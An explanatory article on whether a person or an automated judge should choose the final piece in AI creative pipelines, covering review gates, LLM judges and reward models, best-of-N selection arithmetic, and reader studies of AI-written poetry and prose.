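# Human or automated choice of the final piece in AI creative pipelines

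## What it means for a pipeline to wait for a human choice

A creative pipeline is a sequence of steps, most of them automatic, that turns an instruction into finished stories, images or designs. Generative models make it easy to produce far more pieces than anyone wants to publish, so many pipelines include a step that selects one. A program can make this choice, but some pipelines stop and wait for a person to make it. Waiting takes time and attention, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how well people and programs choose, and on what counts as a good choice.

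### One story out of a hundred

In an invented example, a small magazine publishes one story of at most 150 words every morning. Overnight, a language model receives the same instruction a hundred times and writes a hundred stories, called candidates, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Simple programs then remove the candidates that run over the limit, break off mid-sentence or nearly repeat another one, leaving 64. An automated judge, which is any program that scores or ranks candidates, puts the 64 in order, and the top five become the shortlist. At eight o'clock, an editor opens a page with the five stories, reads them and clicks on one. The pipeline then adds a title and publishes it.

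The pipeline consists of generation, filtering, a shortlist, a final choice and a release. The chooser is whoever or whatever makes the final choice, here the editor. Programs filter out 95 of the hundred stories before the editor sees any, so if the best story ranked sixth, the editor cannot choose it.

Engineers described this division of labour long before language models. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints the ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. At level 3, the computer "narrows the selection down to a few", which is a shortlist. At level 5, it carries out its own suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6, it gives the human a limited time to object before it goes ahead. Shneiderman dislikes the list because it implies that every gain in automation takes away some human control. The magazine illustrates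 his complaint, since a machine writes every word and a person still chooses which story appears.

### Blocking and non-blocking review

If no story appears until the editor chooses one, the final choice is a blocking stage, a step that holds the pipeline until someone completes it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a human as "in the loop" of a process if it cannot produce an output without that human's contribution, which they call a gate. A human is "on the loop" if the process produces outputs by default and the human can prevent or change them, which they call a switch. On their account, the single step from level 5 to level 6 on the old scale turns a gate into a switch.

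A practical test is whether the pipeline stops when nobody acts. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate even if it has become routine. So a magazine's pipeline still waits for an editor who clicks the top story every morning without reading the others, even though the ranking program effectively makes the choice.

Ordinary software already offers gates of this kind. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI pipelines, documents a function that suspends a run, saves its state and "waits indefinitely" for a person's answer. When the run resumes, however, the interrupted step restarts from the beginning. The magazine's pipeline therefore has to generate the stories in one step and pause for the editor in another. If one step did both, the editor's choice of "number three" would trigger a hundred new stories and then apply to the new third story, which nobody has read.

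Deadlines can make it harder to tell whether a pipeline waits for a human choice. GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a manual page of the code-hosting service, describes two settings that make a job wait. With required reviewers, the job proceeds only after one of the named people approves it. A wait timer holds the job for a fixed period, from one minute to 30 days, and then lets it run whether or not anyone has looked at it. Only the required reviewers make the job depend on a human choice. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, a job that nobody approves within 30 days fails automatically, so even after that deadline nothing is released without approval.

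A magazine that does not want to depend on its editor's alarm clock has three common alternatives.

In **review after release**, the pipeline publishes its own pick, and the editor reads it later and may withdraw it. The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Glossary* calls the equivalent policy in programming commit-then-review. Developers change the code at will, and a colleague can veto a change afterwards, which forces them to undo it. The opposite policy, review-then-commit, requires agreement first. According to the glossary, commit-then-review may let more bugs through. Published stories are harder to undo than code because people have already read them.

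An editor can spot-check a sample, reading perhaps one published story in twenty and looking for patterns, such as too many endings that reveal the narrator is dead. Baum and Laux class this kind of periodic review as correction of the process. The editor can rewrite the instruction or tighten a filter, which may improve later stories but doesn't change those already published. If the review takes place before a batch is published, the editor can still stop an individual story, however long the batch has to wait.

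A pipeline can give the editor a veto that lapses after a deadline. For example, it might show the editor its pick at eight and publish it at nine unless the editor objects. The Apache Software Foundation calls its version of this rule lazy consensus, and its example message announces a change that will go in "if no-one objects within three days". The foundation does not allow lazy consensus for code changes under its review-then-commit policy, which is right because silence doesn't show that anyone has reviewed the change.

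In all three alternatives, a program has already picked the story. Without the block, the automated judge makes the choice and the human checks it. A pipeline can also combine the two approaches. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers build AI agents, describes systems that run on their own and stop for a person only on certain signals, such as confidence below a threshold. The magazine could call in its editor only when the top two stories score almost the same.

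### How an automated judge works

Automated judges for creative work come in two main kinds. One is the LLM judge, a general large language model prompted to evaluate work without additional training. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the practice as using such models for "scoring, ranking, or selection". The prompt contains the story, an instruction to evaluate it and usually a rubric, which *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes as a checklist of criteria for a high-quality output. The magazine's rubric might list an ending that follows from the opening, at least one detail the reader could not have guessed, and no stock phrases.

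The judge can then work in one of two ways. The first is scoring, in which it is given one story and returns a number, perhaps 7 out of 10. This takes only one call per story, but the scores can be inconsistent. In *Evolution & Foundation*, Banarse, Todd and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini score computer-made sculptures from 0 to 1,000. They found that one call might spread its scores up to 500, while another with the same images and prompt put nearly everything at 0. They were using Gemini 1.5, now an old model, and suspect that a randomness setting explains part of the difference. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) identify a more systematic fault, which is that a rubric defining each score works like a multiple-choice question, and the models they tested tended to choose options at particular places in the list. The order of the criteria also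 shifted the scores. Shuffling the options a few times and averaging the results reduces the error for most models.

In two-way comparison, the judge sees two stories and answers "A" or "B". *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses this setup for its story judges. The prompt told the model to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, and because models tend to favour one position, the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also wrote five versions of the prompt by hand and kept the one that did best on a validation set, since a judge's verdicts depend on its prompt as well as its model. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of candidates. To find a winner, Motwani and colleagues compared every candidate with every other and took the one with the highest share of wins. With this method, five stories make 10 pairs, or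 20 calls with both orders, and a hundred stories make 4,950 pairs. Showing the model everything at once avoids these comparisons, but when Banarse and colleagues tried it with twelve images, Gemini seemed to overlook some of the later ones entirely. A judge may also rate its own model family's writing higher than the writing deserves, which is called self-preference.

A reward model is the other kind of automated judge. It learns from recorded human choices to predict which of two pieces people will prefer. Fein and colleagues built theirs from 43,827 pairs of stories on a Reddit forum where users answer writing prompts and readers vote; in each pair, the story with more votes counts as the human choice. They took an existing language model and added a final layer that turns its internal summary of a text into a single number. The model reads each story alone, so it never sees the two side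 by side. The Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, converts the two numbers into a prediction:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(s_B - s_A)}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two stories. If story A scores 1.2 and story B scores 0.4, then $s_B - s_A$ is −0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.449, and the model's predicted probability that people will pick A is 1/1.449, or about 0.69. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. In training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.37 if people preferred A and 1.17 if they preferred B. Training adjusts the model over thousands of such pairs to reduce the total penalty, which pushes the scores of preferred stories up and those of rejected stories down.

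The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same 69%, and a single score doesn't show whether a story is good enough to print. A prediction of 69% also means that readers are predicted to prefer the other story 31% of the time. Always choosing the higher-scoring story will therefore often go against a reader's preference, even if the formula's predictions are accurate.

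In daily use, LLM judges and reward models differ mainly in how the magazine corrects them. It can change an LLM judge's priorities by editing a sentence of the rubric, but changing a reward model's priorities requires new human choices and another round of training. The advantage of a reward model is that it can rank a hundred stories by scoring each one once, without comparing them in pairs.

### Choosing is not reviewing, editing or approving

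People who say that a human should stay in a creative pipeline may have different jobs in mind. A chooser receives several finished candidates and returns one of them unaltered. A reviewer receives one piece and returns comments. An editor, in the strict sense, changes the text. An approver receives one piece and answers yes or no, which requires some idea of a minimum standard. A chooser can pick the best of five dull stories without one, and will do so unless the page has a button for "none of these". LangChain's documentation describes approving and editing as separate patterns. A release vote at the Apache Software Foundation is purely an approval. Members inspect a single package, which is released if at least three binding votes favour it and those votes outnumber the votes against.

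Whether people can edit the text or only comment on it can change the results. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories through a chain of planning, writing, reviewing and revising, with people in one role and GPT-4 Turbo in the others. Diversity, a measure of how much stories from the same prompt differed, was 0.19 for all-AI chains, 0.21 with human reviewers, whose comments the AI could ignore, and 0.40 with human revisers, who could edit the text themselves. Outside raters gave stories from the reviewer chains 5.33 out of 7 for creativity and those from the reviser chains 4.54, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each chain carried only one story, so nobody chose between finished stories, and the experiment cannot settle who should make the magazine's final choice.

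The same problem arises in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people and AI creating together. It describes a study in which students rated design ideas from GPT-3.5 and then revised their own designs. How accurately the students judged the AI's ideas did not predict how good their revisions were. As the reviewers point out, the study measured revision, not selection, so it doesn't show that human judgement adds little when choosing a final piece. Real editors often do both. If the magazine's editor picks story three and also cuts its last sentence, and readers like the result, both the choice and the cut deserve some of the credit.

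In evolutionary art, a program breeds images or shapes and a person only chooses which ones survive. Early examples include Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs" and Karl Sims's interactive graphics. In the early 1980s the artist William Latham drew family trees of forms by hand, some of them ten metres long with around a thousand forms. He and the mathematician Stephen Todd then built Mutator (1989), a program that proposes mutations for the artist to select. Banarse and colleagues explain that the artist sees 16 forms on screen and picks some, and the program replaces the rest with mutated copies of those picked. Todd and Latham also co-wrote the 2026 work in which Gemini does the picking, making 1,600 two-way choices in a run of about three hours. Choices in evolutionary art steer what the program makes next, whereas the magazine's choice ends the process. Image generators such as Midjourney and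 DALL-E have made a simpler form of selection familiar. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, note that these tools often show several variants in a grid, leaving the user to decide which ideas survive. Selection is also part of some art projects. Youngblood and colleagues count the decision about which output to print among the human contributions to *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, the machine-generated picture that Christie's sold in 2018, and in the art project Botto an online community votes on the machine's images.

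### The question

A fair comparison of human and automated choice keeps every step before the choice the same. If the editor picks from five stories and the automated judge from all 64, a difference in the results may come from the shortlist, or from revision if the editor can also revise. Both should therefore receive the same five stories and return one of them unchanged.

Researchers all speak of "quality", but they judge it by different standards. Fein and colleagues use readers' votes on Reddit. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) relies on creative professionals, who compare outputs in pairs, rate them on three dimensions and write down their reasons. Motwani and colleagues use human raters for their main result, but when they test whether a model can pick out its own best stories, they use the verdict of a stronger model, GPT-5.2. Each standard favours some choosers over others.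 A language model's verdict may favour choosers that share its habits, and readers' votes favour a reward model trained on such votes. If the magazine exists to express its editor's taste, the editor's considered pick is correct by definition, and an automated judge can at best match it. Deciding who should pick from a given shortlist is therefore of little use without also deciding how to judge the pick, and vice versa.

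## How much quality is gained by choosing among candidates

The value of a choice depends on how much the candidates differ in quality and how well the chooser can judge those differences. Suppose the magazine's standard is the average rating its readers would give a story. If readers would rate all hundred stories nearly the same, it hardly matters who chooses. If ratings would vary widely but the chooser's verdicts are unrelated to them, the choice is no better than a random pick. A short formula covers the cases in between.

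### The gain formula

Call the candidates' average quality μ and their spread σ. The spread is the standard deviation. If quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), about two thirds of the stories lie within one σ of the average. A chooser's accuracy, ρ, is the correlation between the chooser's scores and quality, and it runs from 0 for a lottery to 1 for a perfect ranking. Best-of-N selection means generating N candidates and keeping the one that the chooser ranks highest. Compared with publishing a candidate at random, it gains on average

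$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma\,e_N$$

where $e_N$ is the average value of the highest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gets this result by treating a chooser's score as a mixture of quality and luck:

$$S = \rho\,Q + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;Z$$

Here Q is how far a candidate's quality is from the average, in units of σ, and Z is a random error unrelated to quality. The two weights keep the spread of the scores at 1 and make their correlation with quality equal to ρ. A candidate with score s has an expected quality of ρs, because part of any high score is luck. With ρ = 0.5, a story that scores 2 is on average 1σ better than the pool's average. The highest of N scores averages $e_N$, so the winner's expected quality is $\rho\,e_N$.

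The values of $e_N$ come from an integral,

$$e_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

in which φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and $\Phi(x)^{N-1}$ is the probability that the other N − 1 draws all fall below x.

| Candidates (N) | $e_N$ | Gain with ρ = 0.5 | Gain with ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51σ | 0.82σ |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58σ | 0.93σ |
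| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77σ | 1.23σ |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88σ | 1.41σ |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25σ | 2.01σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62σ | 2.59σ |

Going from one candidate to ten adds 1.54 to $e_N$, from ten to a hundred adds 0.97, and from a hundred to a thousand adds 0.73. The gains shrink because a new candidate helps only if it is better than every earlier one. The hundredth story has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, and when it is, the margin is usually small.

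In this formula, the gain is proportional to the chooser's accuracy, ρ. A chooser with ρ = 0.8 gains 1.6 times as much as one with ρ = 0.5, whatever the number of candidates. The more accurate chooser gains about as much from ten stories as the less accurate one gains from a hundred. To match what the more accurate chooser gains from a hundred, the less accurate one would need about 20,000. These two values of ρ are invented for illustration, and real accuracy varies with the judge and the kind of work.

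The same arithmetic explains why winners tend to be worse than their scores suggest. Arbuzov (2026) calculates the size of this gap in *Decision System Engineering*, which models how the errors of fallible judges pass through a selection process. Suppose the magazine's filter estimates quality without bias, but its errors are large enough to reduce its accuracy to 0.5. The top story of a hundred then scores about 5σ above average, while its quality is on average only 1.25σ above. That story is still the best choice based on those scores. But if the magazine also prints only stories that score above a fixed bar, many that pass won't be good enough, and generating more candidates makes this worse.

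### Why the best candidate matters more than the average

Companies that collect ideas for new products are in much the same position as the magazine. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, point out that a company can discard its bad ideas, so a dreadful idea does no more harm than a mediocre one. Success depends on the best idea, whose quality rises with the number of ideas, their average quality and their variance. Variance is therefore useful here, although managers try to avoid it in most business operations.

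That advice holds only if the chooser can find the good stories. The expected quality of the published story is μ + ρσ$e_N$, so the benefit of a wide spread is proportional to the chooser's accuracy, ρ. Suppose the magazine turns up the randomness of its language model, which widens the spread by a quarter but makes the average story 0.3σ worse. A perfect chooser with a hundred stories gains 0.63σ from the wider spread, for a net gain of 0.33σ. A filter with ρ = 0.5 choosing from the same hundred gains 0.31σ and roughly breaks even. An editor with ρ = 0.8 who sees only five random stories gains 0.23σ and ends up slightly worse off.

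The average quality of the candidates also matters, and it can have a large effect on which ones rank highest. Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 product ideas that business students had written in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. All were for products that college students might buy for under $50, and about 20 college-age people rated how likely they were to buy each one. Average purchase intent was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's, and 49.3% for GPT-4's when the prompt included six successful past ideas. The spread was similar in all three groups, so the difference of six to nine points in the average was enough for GPT-4 to supply 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas. With only about 20 ratings each, some of those 40 probably ranked that high by luck, but luck alone would not explain GPT-4's share.

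GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike than the students'. Terwiesch and colleagues converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then computed the similarity of every pair. The average similarity was 0.22 for the students and over 0.41 for GPT-4. Near-duplicates reduce the benefit of generating more candidates, because a hundred stories with only sixty distinct ones among them give closer to sixty chances of finding a good one.

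How varied the candidates are depends partly on how the pipeline generates them. Using GPT-4o, a later model, the researchers scored diversity as one minus the average similarity between ideas. A standard request for many ideas at once scored 0.68. Adding randomly generated personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised the score to 0.76, close to the students' 0.77. Asking for a single idea in each of many separate sessions lowered it to 0.45. The magazine's overnight run resembles this last method because it gives the model the same instruction a hundred times. Varying the instruction might therefore help the magazine more than generating another hundred stories. It is uncertain how much quality this would add, since ideas that differ more in meaning don't necessarily differ more in quality. GPT-4's ideas varied in quality about as much as the students' did, even though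 they were so alike.

### A filter and a person in sequence

At the magazine, an automated filter cuts the hundred stories to five before the editor chooses. We assume the filter's accuracy is 0.5 and the editor's is 0.8, and we ignore the simple programs that discard broken stories.

The filter alone, choosing from 100 stories, gains 0.5 × 2.51 = 1.25σ. The editor alone, choosing from five random stories, gains 0.8 × 1.16 = 0.93σ. Using both gains less than the sum of these figures, because the filter gives the editor five stories rather than only the highest-scoring one, and those five vary less in quality than five random stories would.

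The five highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution average about 2.02. Multiplying the filter's accuracy by this number puts the shortlist's average quality at 0.5 × 2.02 = 1.01σ above the pool's average.

With an accuracy of 0.5, the filter's scores account for 0.5² = 25% of the variance in quality. Filtering does not change the other 75%. Among the five top scorers, which form the shortlist, the variance of the filter's scores falls from 1 to about 0.14. The variance of quality within the shortlist is therefore 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.785, which gives a standard deviation of 0.886σ.

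**The editor's accuracy inside the shortlist.** The editor's errors are as large as before, but the differences in quality that they obscure are smaller. The variance of the editor's scores is now 0.8² × 0.785 + 0.6² = 0.862, and the editor's accuracy falls to

$$\rho' = \frac{0.8 \times 0.886}{\sqrt{0.862}} \approx 0.763$$

The editor's choice among these five stories adds 0.763 × 0.886 × 1.163 ≈ 0.79σ, bringing the total to 1.01σ + 0.79σ = 1.80σ.

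| Arrangement | Stories the editor reads | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Editor chooses from 5 random stories | 5 | 0.93σ |
| Filter chooses from 100 | 0 | 1.25σ |
| Filter cuts 100 to 5, editor chooses | 5 | 1.80σ |
| Editor chooses from 100 | 100 | 2.01σ |

A story 1.80σ above average is better than about 96% of the raw candidates, compared with 89% for one at 1.25σ. Reading five stories gives the editor about nine tenths of the gain from reading all hundred.

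In this example, waiting for the editor raises the quality of the published story by 1.80σ − 1.25σ = 0.55σ, since the magazine would otherwise print the filter's first choice. This gain requires a fairly accurate editor. One who chose at random would get the shortlist's average of 1.01σ, which is worse than the filter's pick. The break-even accuracy is about 0.27. Below that, a magazine that wants quality by this standard would do better to publish the filter's top-ranked story.

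### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that quality follows a normal distribution. For a shortlist of five, an unusual distribution can't raise the gain by much. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) cites a result from 1954 which implies that the best of N independent draws from any one distribution averages at most

$$\sigma\,\frac{N-1}{\sqrt{2N-1}}$$

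above the mean. For five candidates this limit is 1.33σ, not far above the normal value of 1.16σ. For a hundred it is 7.0σ, nearly three times the normal value.

Two invented pools of stories show what this can mean for the magazine. In the first, nine stories in ten are equally good and the tenth breaks off mid-sentence. The best of a hundred is only 0.33σ above average, and once a simple program has removed the broken stories, an editor gains nothing by choosing among the rest. In the second, one story in a hundred is a masterpiece and the others are equally ordinary. A perfect chooser gains on average 0.39σ from five stories, which rarely include a masterpiece, but 6.3σ from a hundred. Here the editor depends entirely on the filter, because a filter that rejects the masterpiece for being unusual loses almost all the available gain.

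The two-stage calculation also assumes that the filter's errors are unrelated to the editor's. In practice, both might overrate vivid opening lines. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors lowers the total gain only from 1.80σ to 1.77σ. The filter's errors probably raised the scores of all five shortlisted stories, so those errors vary less within the shortlist and distort the editor's comparison less. Correlated errors reduce the gain more when the second chooser is no more accurate than the first. A second automated judge with an accuracy of 0.5 and unrelated errors would bring the total to 1.48σ, whereas one with identical errors would pick the filter's top story again, for a total of 1.25σ.

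Shared errors do the most damage when a pipeline averages several judges' scores to get a more accurate one. In theory, averaging four judges that each have an accuracy of 0.5 and unrelated errors gives an accuracy of 0.76, nearly as good as the editor's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the result is only 0.51. Similarly, according to Arbuzov, a committee of twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 removes about as much bias as 1.1 independent evaluators would. A committee of similar language models may well have biases this strongly correlated.

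The formula implies that a judge should capture a share ρ of the gain a perfect chooser would get, so a judge with ρ = 0.5 should capture half. Landesberg tested this on real selections by five judges, using 500 chatbot users' questions with four candidate answers each, rather than stories. The share captured was within about six percentage points of ρ, which is good agreement for such a simple formula. However, the judge's accuracy has to come from comparing answers to the same question. A judge that only recognises which questions tend to get good answers may have a fairly high overall correlation, but it can't choose between the answers to any one question.

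On a larger set of 5,000 questions, a judge with ρ = 0.27 captured only 21% of the possible gain. Landesberg attributes much of the shortfall to ties. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a separate calculation that held the judge's errors constant, replacing a continuous scale with five levels cut the captured share from 58% to 41%. A magazine whose filter rates pieces from one to five stars therefore loses some of the differences in quality that the filter can detect.

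Landesberg also ran a pilot in which one model wrote all the candidates, as at the magazine. The judge captured 2% of the possible gain. The pilot had 24 questions, too few to be conclusive, but its result is a reason to measure the gain on a pipeline's own output before relying on the formula.

### How readers responded to human selection

A few experiments have compared machine-written poems selected by people with unselected poems from the same machine. *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020) used GPT-2, a 2019 language model far weaker than current ones, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. Its two experiments had 830 participants in total, including 30 who wrote poems.

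In the first experiment, the researchers selected GPT-2's poems and paired them with poems by those untrained writers. Readers could not tell which was which, guessing correctly 50.2% of the time, though they preferred the human poem in 57% of comparisons. This experiment included no unselected machine poems, so it could not measure the effect of selection.

Köbis and Mossink's second experiment tested how much choosing among candidates matters. They gave GPT-2 the opening two lines of poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse and had it write several continuations of each. Some readers saw the continuation the researchers agreed was best, while others saw one drawn at random from the same set. Each reader saw ten pairs of a human and a machine poem and could earn money for identifying the human one. Readers were right 6.55 times out of ten with randomly drawn poems, clearly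 better than guessing, and 5.37 times with picked poems. The result for picked poems came from 96 readers and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so those readers may still have done slightly better than guessing. The difference between the two groups is much clearer.

Selection made GPT-2's poems considerably harder to recognise but only slightly more popular. A separate group of readers preferred the professional's poem in an average of 6.69 of ten pairs when the GPT-2 poem was chosen at random, and in 6.23 when the researchers chose it. GPT-2's share of wins therefore rose from about 33% to 38%, and most readers still preferred the professionals. Köbis and Mossink chose the poems themselves, knowing what they hoped to find, and they suggest that later studies have participants choose instead.

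AI-written poems can now pass as human without a person choosing the best ones. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.5 continue Czech poems and used every continuation unchanged. Their 126 readers, all native speakers, correctly identified whether the author was human or AI only 45.8% of the time, and on average rated the AI poems at least as highly as the human ones. If readers can't spot unselected AI poems, their failure to spot selected ones is no longer evidence that selection helps. Ratings of the poems themselves are more useful for judging whether it does.

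Jimpei Hitsuwari, Yoshiyuki Ueda and colleagues at Kyoto University collected such ratings in *Does human–AI collaboration lead to more creative art?*, published online in 2022. They used haiku from AI Issa-kun, a program developed at Hokkaido University. Three people rated the program's haiku, and those they rated highly formed one group, according to Kyoto University's *人間とAIのコラボレーションは、より創造的なアートにつながる* (2022). The researchers drew a second group at random from the program's output and took a third from an anthology of human poets' work. Then 385 other people rated the haiku for beauty without knowing who had written them.

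Human-selected AI haiku received an average score of 4.56 out of 7, compared with 4.14 for randomly selected AI haiku and 4.15 for haiku by poets including Kobayashi Issa and Takahama Kyoshi, according to Jiji Press' *AIとの共作、プロ上回る 俳句評価で実験* (2022). The same program wrote both sets of AI haiku, so the 0.42-point difference between them is a fairly direct measure of how much human selection added.

The pickers and most of the readers were amateurs, as Kyoto University acknowledges, and experts might have judged the haiku quite differently. In the formula, the result means that the amateur pickers' accuracy at predicting amateur taste was above zero. It doesn't show that the picker had to be a person, because the haiku experiment, like the second GPT-2 experiment, compared human choice with chance, and an automated judge with any positive accuracy should also beat chance on average.

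## What human preference data says about quality

Calculating a chooser's accuracy, ρ, requires a measure of quality, and for creative work that measure is nearly always human preference data, meaning recorded choices, votes or ratings. The haiku experiment relied mostly on amateur readers, and LitBench relies on Reddit voters. The same chooser might have had a different ρ if other people had judged the work, or if they had been asked a different question.

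### Kinds of preference data

| Data | What people do | What affects the result besides quality |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes and likes | Mark a piece they happened to see | When it appeared, how many others competed for attention |
| Two-way choices | Pick the better of two pieces | Length, formatting, a strong opening |
| Rating scales | Give each piece a number | Personal strictness, a general impression that colours every answer |
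| Expert panels | Rate or compare with trained judgement | Professional fashion, the small number of judges |
| Sales and clicks | Pay for a piece or open it | Price, publicity, title and cover |

Unequal exposure distorts upvotes more than other preference data, because people vote only on what they see. Artbreeder, a site for making images with AI, hosts daily "remix parties" in which users alter and recombine versions of a starting image and like the ones they enjoy. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) models the likes received by 130,882 images from 368 parties. Its estimates imply that an image one standard deviation more novel than average got about 4% more likes. An image got about 21% fewer likes if it entered the party one standard deviation later, and also about 21% fewer if the party was one standard deviation larger. Raw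 likes used as quality scores would therefore largely measure how early an image was entered.

A two-way choice avoids this problem because the same person sees both pieces, but that person may still choose for reasons an editor would reject. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models with preference data, the beginning of a text has a disproportionate influence on people's choices. They also tend to favour longer answers, certain formatting and text that agrees with them. Length is one of the easier biases to detect and correct, and the magazine's 150-word limit already removes much of it. It is harder to correct for people choosing a dull story because of its dazzling first sentence.

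Scoring very short stories separately for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness added rather little detail in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024). The four ratings correlated at 0.64 to 0.74 among non-experts and at 0.83 to 0.89 among experts. Raters also differ in strictness. To compare them, *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) rescaled each reader's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1.

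Another weakness of data from paid online workers is that it may not come from a person. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) cites an estimate that 33–46% of workers on such platforms used language models to do their tasks, so a preference recorded as human can be an LLM's judgment. Partly for this reason, the researchers recruited writing professors, literary agents and creative writing students instead.

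Sales are stronger evidence than likes because they show that someone wanted a piece enough to pay for it. But sales measure the value of a purchase, which depends partly on price. In their review of collective creativity, Youngblood and colleagues report that as AI-assisted books went from almost none of the new releases in 2022 to more than half in 2025, new releases on Amazon roughly tripled and their average quality fell. Yet the estimated benefit to readers, beyond what they paid, rose by about 7%, because the new releases included more moderately good books. The reviewers call that figure an economic proxy, not a measure of literary merit. Clicks are even weaker evidence than sales, since a reader clicks before reading.

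### What people prefer when they don't know the author

The best-known blind comparison, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, is Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They took five fairly short, not very famous poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky. For each poet, they asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the same style and kept the first five it wrote, regardless of quality. In one experiment, participants tried to tell the human poems from the AI ones and were right 46.6% of the time.

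In the other experiment, 696 people rated ten of the hundred poems, five written by humans and five by AI, on 14 qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery told some participants who wrote the poems and told others nothing. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the data from the 230 people who weren't told. These readers rated the AI poems higher than the human ones, although the comparison included only five human poems.

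Porter and Machery think the machine poems won partly because they were easier to understand. Participants explaining their guesses about authorship used phrases like "doesn't make sense" more often for the human poems. A casual reader can get something right away from a poem that states its mood plainly, but may not have the time or desire to study a difficult one. About 90% of the participants were casual readers who read poetry a few times a year or less.

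In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) accepts this explanation but rejects the original paper's title. Davis, a computer scientist, found that nearly all the AI poems used the same regular metres and most used four-line stanzas with simple rhymes. A rule based on these features identifies about 88% of the poems correctly. On this view, readers failed to tell the poems apart because they didn't know what ChatGPT's verse was like, and a few labelled examples would have taught them. Davis also suspects that the choice of poets mattered, and that Kipling, Frost or Dorothy Parker, who wrote more accessible verse, might have done better than T. S. Eliot.

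A blind test of more recent writing, most of it prose, was close. In 2026 the *New York Times* published a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson in which readers chose between short passages by well-known writers and versions by Claude Opus 4.5. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports that more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI text. A blog post, *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, lists the split for each pair. Claude won 65% of votes against Carl Sagan's science writing but only 44–50% against the four literary passages, including ones by Cormac McCarthy and Hilary Mantel. (These figures average 51%, so they probably come from a different date than the total.) Without the Sagan pair, the human writers would have been slightly ahead. FlowingData (2026), a site about data and design, points out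 that such short passages don't test whether a writer can stay coherent over a longer piece, though this matters less for a magazine of 150-word stories.

Readers who aren't told who made a work still guess, and they tend to guess "human" for work they prefer. Chen and colleagues also analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human and then named a favourite. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their own favourite, after adjustment for the person and the picture. The two pictures most often named as favourites were AI-made. In the poetry data, each extra rating point went with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance of a "human" guess. These data don't establish whether believing a work is human-made leads people to like it or liking it leads them to believe it is human-made. Telling readers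 who wrote a text also changes their ratings, so a magazine that wants to compare the stories themselves should withhold the author and ask readers to guess only after they have stated a preference.

### Experts and lay readers disagree

Ismayilzada and colleagues asked about 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of up to five sentences around three cue words, such as *stamp*, *letter* and *send*. Three kinds of judges then rated the stories without being told who had written them. The judges were two "experts" (psychology graduate students with creative writing experience), 96 people without such training, and three LLMs (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4). Their average creativity ratings, out of 5, were as follows.

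| Judges | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The LLM judges preferred the same group as the non-experts, by a wider margin. A magazine that replaced an expert editor with an LLM judge from this study would therefore have reversed which group it favored.

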